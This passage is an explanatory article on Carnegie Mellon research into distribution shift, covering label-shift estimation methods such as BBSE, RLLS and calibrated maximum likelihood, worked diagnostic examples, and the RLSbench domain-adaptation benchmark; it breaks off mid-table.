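# Carnegie Mellon research on distribution shift and the fragility of fine-tuned models

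## Distribution shift, fine-tuning and the Carnegie Mellon groups that study them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. This difference alone can make a model that passed all its developers' tests perform badly in use. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) took a neural network that already had some general training and trained it further on labelled satellite images from North America. Its task was to sort the images into 62 categories, such as "hospital" or "impoverished settlement". The network named the right category for 56.5% of new North American images, but for only 32.0% of images from Africa and Europe. That is still far better than guessing, which would succeed less than 2% of the time, but it is a poor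 basis for mapping poverty or planning aid.

Adding images from the missing places does not necessarily close the gap. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used the same collection of satellite images in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, but trained their model on several regions, including Africa. The model reached 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

Since 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh have studied how models fail under distribution shift. They have also studied how further training on new material affects a model's earlier abilities. The two problems arise together in current practice because developers train a model in several stages on very different data, then release it to users whose data differ again.

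### What changes and what stays fixed

Write x for an input, such as an image or a patient's symptoms, and y for the correct label. A source of data then amounts to a joint probability distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Each factorisation gives one textbook form of shift. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed, so the right answer for any particular input stays the same. For example, a wildlife camera in a new forest may take more pictures at night, but the correct label for a picture of a deer is still "deer". A model that had learned p(y|x) correctly for every possible input would need no revision. Real models learn from a finite sample and are most reliable on inputs that resemble many of its examples, so a new mix of inputs can make them less accurate.

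In *label shift* the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x|y) stays fixed: the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose that 90% of people with some illness cough, and 10% of people without it. If 1% of the population is ill, a cough means roughly an 8% chance of illness. Let the illness spread to 10% of the population and the same cough means a 50% chance. The coughs are no different, yet p(y|x) has moved a long way, and a model fitted before the outbreak will now miss many cases. With q for the new distribution, the correction follows from Bayes' rule:

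q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · q(y) / p(y)

One multiplies the old model's probability for each class by the ratio of new to old class frequency, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This requires knowing the new class frequencies, q(y), but new data usually arrive without labels.

Some assumption about what stays fixed is necessary, because unlabelled data from a new place give information only about q(x) and are in principle compatible with any labelling of those inputs. Label shift is usually a reasonable assumption when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the label depends on the input. The satellite example probably fits neither strictly, since a hospital in Kenya may look unlike one in Ohio and hospitals may also be more or less common in Kenya. *Relaxed label shift* describes this messier situation, in which class frequencies change freely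 and the inputs within each class also change somewhat.

Koh and colleagues instead describe shifts by where the data come from. They treat all data as a mixture of *domains*, each with its own distribution P_d. A domain might be one hospital, one camera or one region in one year. The training and test distributions are weighted sums of the P_d, with different weights. If the test domains are absent from training, as when a tumour detector moves to a new hospital, the problem is *domain generalization*. If every test domain appeared in training but in different proportions, the problem is *subpopulation shift*, and the usual measure is accuracy on the group for which the model performs worst. Their satellite dataset combines the two, with later years absent from training and regions in unequal proportions. Because this description does not specify whether p(y|x) or p(x|y) stays fixed, it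 is more useful for organising tests than for correcting a model.

### Natural shifts, and how to measure their effect

The examples so far are all *natural* shifts, meaning that nobody set out to make the data harder. Koh and colleagues' collection includes photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, tissue slides from five hospitals and product reviews by 2,586 Amazon customers. Much of the earlier work relied on shifts that researchers created, for example by adding noise to photographs or recolouring handwritten digits. Another line of research concerns *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model err. The alterations are often too slight for a person to notice.

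Artificial shifts let experimenters change one known factor at a time, but robustness to them is weak evidence of robustness to other shifts. Koh and colleagues point to models that withstood image corruptions but failed when moved between datasets, and to a method that helped on a standard vision dataset but consistently hurt performance on satellite images.

Some natural shifts barely lower accuracy. The WILDS team examined driving scenes from different locations and Yelp reviews from different users, among other data, and left them out of the benchmark because accuracy did not fall appreciably. The benchmark's ten datasets were therefore selected for harmful shifts, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a change of setting lowers accuracy.

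To measure the damage, researchers test a model twice. *In-distribution* (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is the share on examples from a different source. Kumar and colleagues define the corresponding average errors as

L_id(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] over P_id, and L_ood(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] over P_ood,

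where f is the model and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong output. Only the distribution under the average differs.

When a model is trained in several stages, "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) are usually defined relative to the last, narrow stage. Kumar and colleagues assume that the broad earlier stage included unlabelled or loosely labelled inputs from both distributions. Images from an African hospital can therefore be OOD for the finished classifier even though the underlying network has already processed similar images. A poor OOD result is interesting because the useful knowledge may have been present before the final stage of training.

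### How developers make a model

In the lecture slides *Rethinking fine-tuning to mitigate feature distortion*, Raghunathan divides building a model into *pretraining* on diverse, typically unlabelled data and then adapting the model to something narrower. For a language model, pretraining means predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text.

Every stage of training works the same way. The *loss* measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and training lowers it by adjusting the model's parameters, the numerical weights inside the network, in many small steps. The *learning rate* sets the size of those steps. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved during training, which researchers can test or train further separately. *Perplexity* is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, and lower is better. A model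 that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

It helps to think of a network as two parts. The *feature extractor*, which is nearly all of it, turns an input into a list of numbers that describe it, its *features* or internal representation. The *head* is a last layer that turns those numbers into an answer. In the notation of Kumar and colleagues, for a single output,

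f(x) = vᵀ g_B(x),

where g_B is the feature extractor with parameters B, and v holds the weights of the head. Pretraining supplies a starting value B₀. Someone who wants a land-use classifier then attaches a new head, normally with random weights, and has a choice. In *linear probing* they keep B at B₀ and train only v. In full *fine-tuning* they start from B₀ and let training change B and v together. Fine-tuning can adapt the features to the task, and linear probing cannot. Most language models differ from this picture in one respect: their head, which scores every token in the vocabulary, comes ready from pretraining, so fine-tuning usually involves no random part.

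Two kinds of further training turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. *Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. After it, the model answers questions that it might previously have followed with more questions. *Safety training* teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developers intend. Developers may use example refusals or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of competing answers as the training signal. To test the result, researchers send the model a set of harmful requests and record the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of requests it complies with.

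Training often continues after that. A company may fine-tune the finished assistant on its own documents, or a student may fine-tune it on school mathematics. Such *benign fine-tuning* uses harmless data and isn't intended to weaken safety. Any of these later stages can also cause *forgetting*, the loss of abilities the model had before. Researchers often measure forgetting as a rise in the loss on pretraining data. This is convenient but coarse, because an average over all text can hide the loss of one skill.

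### The people, and where they did the work

Three Carnegie Mellon professors and their students do most of this research, and their groups overlap considerably. Zachary Lipton directs the Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence (ACMI) Lab and is also chief technology officer of Abridge, a company whose software does clerical work for doctors. The lab describes a main theme of his current research as using the causal structure behind data in ways compatible with modern deep learning. Label shift fits that theme well because it assumes that labels cause inputs.

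Lipton and the statistician Sivaraman Balakrishnan co-advised Saurabh Garg. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Garg's 2024 dissertation as *Robust Machine Learning: Detection, Evaluation and Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. Garg names the other two professors, Zico Kolter and Aditi Raghunathan, as members of his thesis committee.

Kolter heads the university's Machine Learning Department and lists AI safety, the security of language models and the effect of data on models among his interests. He co-founded Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and sits on the board of OpenAI, where he chairs the safety and security committee. His doctoral student Sachin Goyal, who often works with Raghunathan, describes his research as the interplay between pretraining and what comes after it. Kolter and Raghunathan also co-advised Christina Baek, who has worked on evaluating models under real-world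 shifts when labels are scarce.

Raghunathan received her doctorate from Stanford in 2021 under Percy Liang, worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley and was due to join Carnegie Mellon in the autumn of 2022. She says she wants to uncover the root causes of failures in frontier models, and that her group studies how pretraining and post-training interact. Her former students and visitors include Suhas Kotha, who finished a master's degree in 2024, and Tanishq Kumar. Both went on to doctoral work at Stanford.

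The 2022 paper with the satellite example also introduced the idea of feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the internal representation of some inputs and leaves that of others nearly unchanged. Its five authors, Ananya Kumar, Raghunathan, Robbie Jones, Tengyu Ma and Liang, all list Stanford as their affiliation. Raghunathan later continued this line of research at Carnegie Mellon, and her subsequent papers appear under that university's name, often with co-authors from elsewhere. WILDS also came mainly from Stanford, with contributors from Berkeley, Cornell, Microsoft and other institutions, but none from Carnegie Mellon.

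The 2025 paper on catastrophic overtraining reports that longer pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning. ML Anthology lists Jacob Mitchell Springer as first author, followed by Goyal, Kaiyue Wen, Tanishq Kumar (a different person from Ananya Kumar of the feature-distortion paper), Xiang Yue, Sadhika Malladi, Graham Neubig and Raghunathan. Neubig, another Carnegie Mellon professor, works on language models.

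Lipton and Kolter collaborated on SafeLM, a family of small language models with safety built into the pretraining data. On the project page for *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues all list Carnegie Mellon as an affiliation. Pratyush Maini also lists the company DatologyAI, Alex Robey and Andy Zou also list Gray Swan AI, and Zou lists the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, as well.

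The subjects range from class frequencies in image data to refusals in chatbots, and the methods seem to have little in common. In her slides, Raghunathan asks how a model can "retain information beyond the limited data used for adaptation", which covers the work on fine-tuning. A slightly broader question, what a trained model retains when someone changes it or moves it to new data, also covers the work on shifted data.

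## Estimating a changed class mix without new labels

Correcting a classifier for label shift requires the new class frequencies, q(y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate them without new labels. The method, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), counts how often the old classifier predicts each class on the new data, then adjusts the counts for the errors the classifier usually makes. It is called "black box" because it needs only the classifier's outputs. At the time, Lipton worked at Carnegie Mellon and Amazon, Wang at Amazon and the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Smola at Amazon.

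Lipton and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a model in August, using the past year's chest X-rays, to detect pneumonia. Only 0.1% of the patients in the training data have pneumonia, and for several months the model flags roughly 0.1% of new patients. In January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the mix of patients must have, but the true rate of pneumonia need not be 5%. The researchers suspect that it is higher, because a model trained on data in which pneumonia is very rare will tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy.

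The size of the gap depends on the model's error rates. If the model catches 60% of pneumonia cases and flagged 0.1% of patients in the autumn, it must also have flagged about 0.04% of healthy people. At those rates, if it flags 5% of patients, about 8.3% of all patients have pneumonia.

### Assumptions and derivation

BBSE requires three things of the *source* (the old, labelled data) and the *target* (the new, unlabelled data):

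1. The label-shift assumption holds, so p(x|y) = q(x|y).
2. Every class that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. A model trained before a disease existed cannot count its cases.
3. The classifier's *confusion matrix* C is invertible. Entry C_ij is the probability, in the source, that the classifier predicts class i and the true class is j. Invertibility fails if, for example, the classifier treats two classes identically, because its predictions then carry no information about which of the two became more common.

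Developers can check the third assumption on labelled source data before deployment. The first is harder to check. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source data to match the estimated class mix, then testing whether the reweighted inputs resemble the target inputs.

Let ŷ = f(x) be the classifier's prediction. The classifier sees only x, so if the inputs within a class have not changed, neither has the mix of predictions it makes for that class:

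q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

A model that catches 60% of pneumonia cases in August also catches 60% in January, however many there are. The share of target inputs that receive the prediction ŷ is therefore

q(ŷ) = Σ_y q(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) · q(y)/p(y)

The last step multiplies and divides by p(y), which brings in the ratio w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the *importance weight* of class y. With the prediction shares q(ŷ) in a vector μ and the weights in a vector w, the equations become

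μ = C w, and so w = C⁻¹ μ

Held-out labelled source data give an estimate of C, and counting the classifier's predictions on the target data gives μ. With k classes, this produces k equations in k unknowns regardless of input size, so an X-ray with a million pixels is no harder to handle than a single symptom. The estimate converges to the true weights as both samples grow, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate and its probabilities are wrong.

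Take a diagnostic model with two classes. In the source, 10% of patients are ill. The model flags 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and 10% of healthy ones (its false-positive rate). In the target it flags 31% of patients. If θ is the new share of ill patients,

0.31 = 0.8 θ + 0.1 (1 − θ), so θ = (0.31 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.30

The weights are 0.30/0.10 = 3 for ill patients and 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78 for healthy ones. The matrix equation agrees:

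flagged: 0.08 × 3 + 0.09 × 0.78 ≈ 0.31

not flagged: 0.02 × 3 + 0.81 × 0.78 ≈ 0.69

The raw figure of 31% is close to 30% only because missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel at this prevalence. In the source data, where 10% of patients are ill, the same model flags 17%. The weights also update individual predictions. If the old model gave a patient a 40% chance of illness, and that estimate was right, the new chance is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.78), or about 72%.

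Epidemiologists had long used this arithmetic to correct for imperfect screening tests. Lipton and colleagues write that they had already submitted their paper when they learned of a 1966 version by Buck and Gart, which Saerens and colleagues (2002) and Forman (2008) had revisited. Their paper adds error guarantees and applies the method to inputs with very many dimensions, such as images.

### Why a weak classifier gives a poor estimate

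With n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target examples and a constant c, Lipton and colleagues prove that with high probability

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

The left side is the squared error of the estimated weights. The bound on it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the sample sizes and rises with the size of the shift, through ‖w‖². The paper's theorem defines σ as the smallest eigenvalue of C, but its proofs use the smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which C scales the length of any vector. Inverting C to recover w can therefore magnify the sampling noise in μ by as much as 1/σ. Halving σ quadruples the bound on the squared error.

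In the worked example σ is about 0.077. It would fall to about 0.012 for a weaker model that flagged 30% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula for the two-class estimate, which divides by the square of the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate. That difference is 0.7 for the first model and 0.1 for the weaker one. With 1,000 labelled source patients and 1,000 target patients, the first model's estimate of 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 36%. The weaker model's interval runs from zero to about 72%, so its estimate is useless.

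The pneumonia example is very hard by this standard. Even for a perfect classifier, σ is no larger than the frequency of the rarest source class, which is 0.001 here. A sample of 10,000 X-rays from the August population would contain about ten pneumonia cases, and the hospital would have to estimate the model's sensitivity from those ten. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend building a training set with equal numbers from every class when it is possible to choose which examples to label.

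The bound describes how errors scale better than it predicts how much data a user needs. It applies only when n exceeds 80 log(n)/σ², which is about 160,000 labelled patients in the worked example. The interval above is informative with only 1,000.

### Testing for a shift and retraining the classifier

The same equations can be used to test whether the class mix has changed. Under the three assumptions, q(y) = p(y) exactly when q(ŷ) = p(ŷ). A user can therefore run the classifier on held-out source data and on the target data, then compare the predicted labels with a standard two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of values could plausibly come from one distribution. Comparing predicted labels is much easier than comparing images, because two-sample tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

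If p(x|y) may also have changed, a difference in the mix of predicted labels still shows that the data differ somehow. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that the data are unchanged, because the inputs can change without changing the mix of predictions.

To correct the classifier, Lipton and colleagues retrain it. They train a first model on half of the labelled data and estimate C on the other half. If σ is below a chosen threshold, they leave every weight at 1. Otherwise they compute ŵ, set any negative weights to zero and train again, multiplying the loss on each example by the weight of its class:

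minimise Σ_i ŵ(y_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

In the worked example, each ill patient would count three times and each healthy one 0.78 times. Negative weights can arise by chance for classes that are rare in the target, and training with them would reward the model for misclassifying those examples. Correcting for a shift that has not happened can also damage the classifier, so the authors recommend running the test first when shifts are sporadic.

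Retraining has proved the weakest part of the proposal. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, cite Byrd and Lipton (2019) for the finding that the weights' effect on deep networks fades in later passes through the training data. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, point to a possible reason. A very large network can fit every training example perfectly, so weighting the examples might not change the trained classifier. Multiplying the finished model's probabilities by the weights, as with the patient above, avoids this problem and requires no retraining.

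### The experiments

Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. To test detection, they split the MNIST training images into three sets of 20,000 and removed a fraction of the fives from the training and validation sets. The classifier was a small network with 256 hidden units, trained for five passes through the data. Without any shift, false alarms occurred at the intended rate. When half the fives were missing, the test on predicted labels detected the shift more reliably than a leading method that compares the images themselves, and nearly as well as an ideal test with access to the true labels.

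To test the weights, the researchers drew random class mixes for the target data from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls the severity of the shift. With ten classes, α = 10 gives a fairly even mix, while at α = 0.1 a few classes usually dominate. On MNIST, they compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, an earlier method that matches the distribution of the inputs. BBSE's error fell faster as the amount of data grew. Kernel mean matching could not handle more than about 8,000 examples, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. The researchers could not run it on CIFAR-10.

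On CIFAR-10, the researchers instead compared the retrained classifier with an unweighted one. In one set of runs, they varied the share of a single class from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and averaged the results over all ten choices of class. In another, they drew 20 random class mixes at each level of α from 1,000 down to 0.001. They report that the weights were accurate and the predictions improved.

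*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) later measured BBSE's error on CIFAR-10 more fully. At α = 0.1, with 2,000 labelled and 2,000 target examples, the median squared error per weight was 0.0044. A typical weight was therefore off by about 0.07, which is small when a dominant class's weight can exceed 4. With 8,000 of each, the squared error fell to 0.0013, close to the 1/n rate in the theory.

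In all these experiments, the researchers created the shift by resampling images class by class, which keeps p(x|y) fixed by design. The results are good evidence that the statistics work when the label-shift assumption holds, but they don't show how often it holds.

### Regularized weights

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, at Irvine, Caltech and ETH Zürich, start from the danger of inverting a nearly singular matrix. With few samples the estimated C can come arbitrarily close to having no inverse, and the weights then become arbitrarily wrong. Their method, Regularized Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS), describes the shift by its distance from no shift at all, θ = w − 1, where θ is now a vector with one entry per class. It then solves

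θ̂ = argmin_θ ‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖, with b̂ = μ̂ − Ĉ1

The first term fits θ to the observed predictions. The second penalises large shifts, and Δ reflects the uncertainty in Ĉ. The final weights are ŵ = 1 + λθ̂, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to trust the estimate. At λ = 0 the method does not use the target data.

In an MNIST experiment with 1,000 source images and five of the ten digits rare, the value of this caution depended on the number of target images. The unweighted classifier was most accurate with very few target images, an intermediate λ was best with 10 to 500, and the full weights were best with more than 1,000.

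RLLS beat BBSE in all of its developers' tests, but an unweighted classifier sometimes beat both, and the developers decline to draw a general conclusion about real data. The comparison by Alexandari and colleagues suggests that the penalty matters mainly when there are many classes relative to the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, at α = 0.1 and the smallest sample size, the penalty lowered the squared error only from 0.0044 to 0.0041. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it lowered the error from 0.83 to 0.46.

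### Maximum likelihood and the role of calibration

BBSE in its basic form reduces each prediction to a single label. A patient with a 51% chance of illness and one with a 99% chance both count as one flagged patient. Saerens and colleagues had proposed in 2002 to use the probabilities themselves and choose the class mix that makes the target data most likely:

ŵ = argmax_w (1/m) Σ_i log Σ_y f_y(x_i) w(y), with w(y) ≥ 0 and Σ_y w(y) p(y) = 1

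Here f_y(x) is the model's probability for class y. The usual algorithm, *expectation maximization* (EM), updates every patient's probability using the current guess for the class mix, then averages those probabilities to get the next guess, and repeats. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the objective is concave, so EM cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the global one.

The method assumes the model's probabilities are accurate, but neural networks are often overconfident. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of illness are in fact ill. *Temperature scaling*, a common fix, divides the network's raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. Alexandari and colleagues found that this often left some classes with too much probability on average, which can appear in the estimate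 as a change in class mix. Their bias-corrected version adds a constant for each class. The table gives their median squared errors on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 with 2,000 examples, in thousandths. The BBSE and RLLS variants shown average probabilities instead of counting labels.

| Estimator | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 3.09 | 3.10 | 2.88 |
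| RLLS | 3.16 | 3.12 | 2.84 |
| Maximum likelihood (EM) | 10.49 | 9.44 | 0.37 |

Once the calibration is right, maximum likelihood goes from the worst of the three methods to the best by a wide margin, while the other two hardly change. Its advantage is largest under severe shift. At α = 10 with 8,000 examples, all three methods have nearly the same error, and on CIFAR-100, RLLS is slightly better in some of the mild shifts.

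Garg, Wu, Lipton and a fourth colleague, all at Carnegie Mellon, explained this pattern in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020). They proved that maximum likelihood converges to the true weights if the model is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. BBSE also requires an invertible confusion matrix. They also gave a two-class example in which any miscalibration leaves an error that more data does not remove.

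Their main observation is that a confusion matrix is a crude calibration tool. It replaces the model's confidence with the frequency of each true class among held-out examples that received the same predicted label. In the worked example, 47% of flagged source patients and 2.4% of the others are ill. If EM starts from a prevalence of 10% and uses only these two numbers, its estimate rises to 16%, 22% and 25%, and converges to 30%, the BBSE answer. In their experiments too, maximum likelihood with this coarse calibration performed about as well as BBSE. With finer calibration, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The gain therefore comes from the information that coarse labels discard, and it matters little whether the method solves equations or maximises a likelihood.

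Garg and colleagues also split the error of maximum likelihood into two parts. One comes from the limited target sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The other comes from miscalibration. More target data do not reduce this part, but more labelled source data can bring it down to the smallest error that the chosen calibration method can achieve. If that minimum is zero, the error bound shrinks at a similar rate to BBSE's as both samples grow. Otherwise, maximum likelihood can retain some error however large the samples are, which BBSE avoids because it does not need calibrated probabilities.

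### Where the methods stand in 2026

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of New South Wales, propose a method that first counts the predictions in which the model is most confident. It then takes the remaining inputs in order of decreasing confidence, adjusts each prediction to the class mix counted so far, and adds the resulting label to the count. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, with bias-corrected scaling and 2,500 validation examples, its squared error was 2.07 thousandths, against 3.16 for EM and 4.66 for RLLS. With *vector scaling*, which also gives each class its own scale factor, the new method's error was 0.78 thousandths and EM's was 0.89. Improving EM's calibration thus reduced the error more than switching to the new method did. Without any calibration, RLLS had the lowest error.

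A good estimate of the class mix does not always make the classifier more useful. Alexandari and colleagues corrected a model that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, after lowering the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points with bias-corrected scaling and by 2.0 without calibration. Under severe shift on their own data, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose only slightly and average recall, the share of each class that the model finds, fell markedly. The correction makes the model less likely to predict classes that have become rare, which suits a goal of overall accuracy but not a hospital that most wants to catch the rare cases.

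The two-class formula is now also used in testing language models. Developers often have one model grade another's answers, and the share it marks correct is biased in the same way as the share of flagged patients. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overrates any model whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any model above that. They correct the bias with the formula from the worked example and add confidence intervals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this correction can rank two models in the wrong order if the judge's error rates differ between them.

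In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) say the confusion-matrix approach is still the most widely adopted because it does not depend on calibration, but they object to treating its output as exact. They put a confidence interval around every entry of C and μ and keep all non-negative weights compatible with those intervals. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest possible weight for each class without inverting C, which took 1.72 seconds for 500 classes.

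Li and colleagues tested the weights in *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible labels meant to include the right one at a stated rate, here 90%. Under extreme simulated shifts, sets based on BBSE's single estimate fell short of that rate, while the wider sets based on the whole range of plausible weights met it. They also tested the method on street scenes, with images from Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Even the true class ratios gave less than 90% coverage there, which suggests that the images within each class had changed too. The wider sets still reached 90%, but the researchers warn that this margin shrinks as the sample grows.

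## Domain adaptation when the label-shift assumption only roughly holds

BBSE and its successors assume that the inputs within each class stay the same. Suppose that 30% of new patients are ill, as in the worked example, but the illness now presents differently. The diagnostic model used to flag 80% of ill patients and now flags only 60%, while it still flags 10% of healthy ones. The share it flags is

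0.6 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.25

BBSE still uses the old sensitivity, so its estimate is

(0.25 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) ≈ 0.21

More data make this answer more precise without moving it towards 30%. In general, let the sensitivity change from s to s′ and the false-positive rate from f to f′. If the true share of ill patients is θ, the estimate converges to

θ + [θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(f′ − f)] / (s − f)

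For a rare illness, the second term dominates. If 1% of patients are ill and the false-positive rate rises from 10% to 15%, BBSE's estimate of the share who are ill is about 8%.

Even in textbook cases of label shift, the distribution of features within each class commonly changes too. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19. As the share of positive cases rose and fell, so did the age of the infected, while treatment protocols and the virus changed.

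### Bounding the change within each class

The formal definition of relaxed label shift leaves the class frequencies free and bounds only the change within each class:

max_y D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε

where D is some measure of distance between distributions and ε is small. One choice for D is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. "The model flags this patient" is such an event, so s and f can each change by at most ε, and the limit of the BBSE estimate is off by at most ε/(s − f). In the worked example an ε of 0.05 permits an error of 7 percentage points. Another choice is the furthest that any input would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

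Checking the bound directly requires labeled target examples, which users of these methods don't have. Even with labels, a finite sample of images can't establish that two distributions are very close. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and do not measure ε for their datasets. Researchers can also disagree about what counts as small. Garg and colleagues describe the shift between CIFAR-10 and a later replication as benign compared with others they tested. In *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025), researchers looked at such a pair, judged that the difference might be too large for the assumption, and simulated milder shifts instead.

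### The benchmark

*Domain adaptation* fits a model to new data using labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Garg and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Amazon Web Services, built RLSbench to test it under relaxed label shift. They used 14 datasets, eleven of images, two of tabular records and one of online comments. Pairing each source with several targets gave 56 pairs. For example, one pair has tumour slides from three hospitals as the source and slides from a fourth as the target, and another has product photographs as the source and clip art as the target. Some targets are held-out source data, so that only the class mix can change.

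The class mix hardly differs between source and target in the original datasets, so the researchers resampled the target to change it. They drew each new mix from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original one, with α set to 10, 3, 1 or 0.5, and also kept the original mix. Two random draws at each of these five settings turned 56 source-target pairs into 560. Because α here multiplies class shares that sum to one, α = 0.5 with ten equally common classes corresponds to only α = 0.05 in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. At that setting, one class usually makes up most of the target.

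The team then trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 methods with a *source-only* classifier, which sees no target data in training. They tuned every method and decided when to stop training it using source data alone, because real users have no target labels. Some earlier papers had used target labels for these choices. Stopping training when target accuracy peaked would have raised it by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, so part of the progress those papers reported may be an artefact of using target labels.

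### Why adaptation can do harm

*Domain-adversarial* methods try to make source and target data look alike inside the network. In DANN, the best-known of them, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell source features from target features. The feature extractor learns to classify source examples while making the discriminator fail, by minimising

(classification loss on the source) − λ × (discriminator loss)

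where λ sets the balance between the two aims. A variant, CDANN, also gives the discriminator the classifier's predictions.

DANN has the wrong objective when the class mix differs between source and target. Suppose half of the source images show cats, but only a tenth of the target images do. If the source and target features become indistinguishable, the classifier head must label the same share of each as cats. A head that is correct on the source will therefore label half of the target images as cats and mislabel at least 40% of all target images.

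*Self-training* methods label the target data with the model's predictions and train on those *pseudo-labels*. FixMatch predicts a label from a lightly altered image and, if the model is confident enough, trains it to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student trains a new model from scratch in each round of self-training. When the class mix has changed, pseudo-labels for rare classes can be mostly wrong. If 90% of target images show dogs, 1% show foxes and the model mistakes 5% of dogs for foxes, more than four in five of its "fox" labels are false.

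*Test-time* methods take a trained source model and adjust a small part of it. BN-adapt uses target data to recalculate the averages and spreads the network uses to standardise its internal signals. TENT does the same, then adjusts a few parameters to make predictions on the target more confident. If most of the target belongs to one class, the new averages largely describe that class, and standardising can remove the signal that identifies it.

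In the experiments, adaptation often beat the source-only classifier when the class mix stayed the same or changed little. At α = 0.5, every popular method except Noisy Student performed worse on average than the source-only classifier on images. Researchers already knew of this failure in domain-adversarial methods, but RLSbench showed that it was much more widespread.

### Resampling and reweighting

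Garg and colleagues combined two known corrections that work with almost any adaptation method:

1. Balance the data during training. Sample the source so that every class is equally common. Before each pass through the data, predict labels for the target and sample it so that every *predicted* class is equally common. Then run the adaptation method as usual.
2. Reweight the finished classifier. Estimate the target class mix q̂(y), by default with RLLS, then multiply the classifier's probability for each class by q̂(y) and rescale.

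The second step applies the Bayes correction for label shift, simplified because the training classes were equally common. It uses an estimator whose main assumption is false here. Adaptation may partly fix this by making the classifier's error rates on the target more like those on the source. Consistent with this, RLLS generally gave better estimates with adapted classifiers than with source-only ones on images and, under severe shifts, on tabular data, but not on text.

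The two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the class mix changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than 0.5 points when the mix stayed the same. The average gains over all five levels of severity were much smaller. The table shows percentage accuracy on images before and after the two steps. The researchers applied only the reweighting to the source-only model.

| Method | All image datasets | Tumour slides | Satellite images |
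|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9 → 69.0 | 77.0 → 77.9 | 69.0 → 70.3 |
| BN-adapt | 69.7 → 70.9 | 85.7 → 89.3 | 65.5 → 65.6 |
| TENT | 69.7 → 71.1 | 82.5 → 88.9 | 66.6 → 66.1 |
| DANN | 70.9 → 71.8 | 86.7 → 88.8 | 60.1 → 54.5 |
| CDANN | 71.4 → 72.3 | 85.5 → 88.5 | 60.8 → 55.2 |
| FixMatch | 73.4 → 74.1 | 86.3 → 86.8 | 68.4 → 66.7 |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 → 69.6 | 79.3 → 79.3 | 68.9 → 68.0 |

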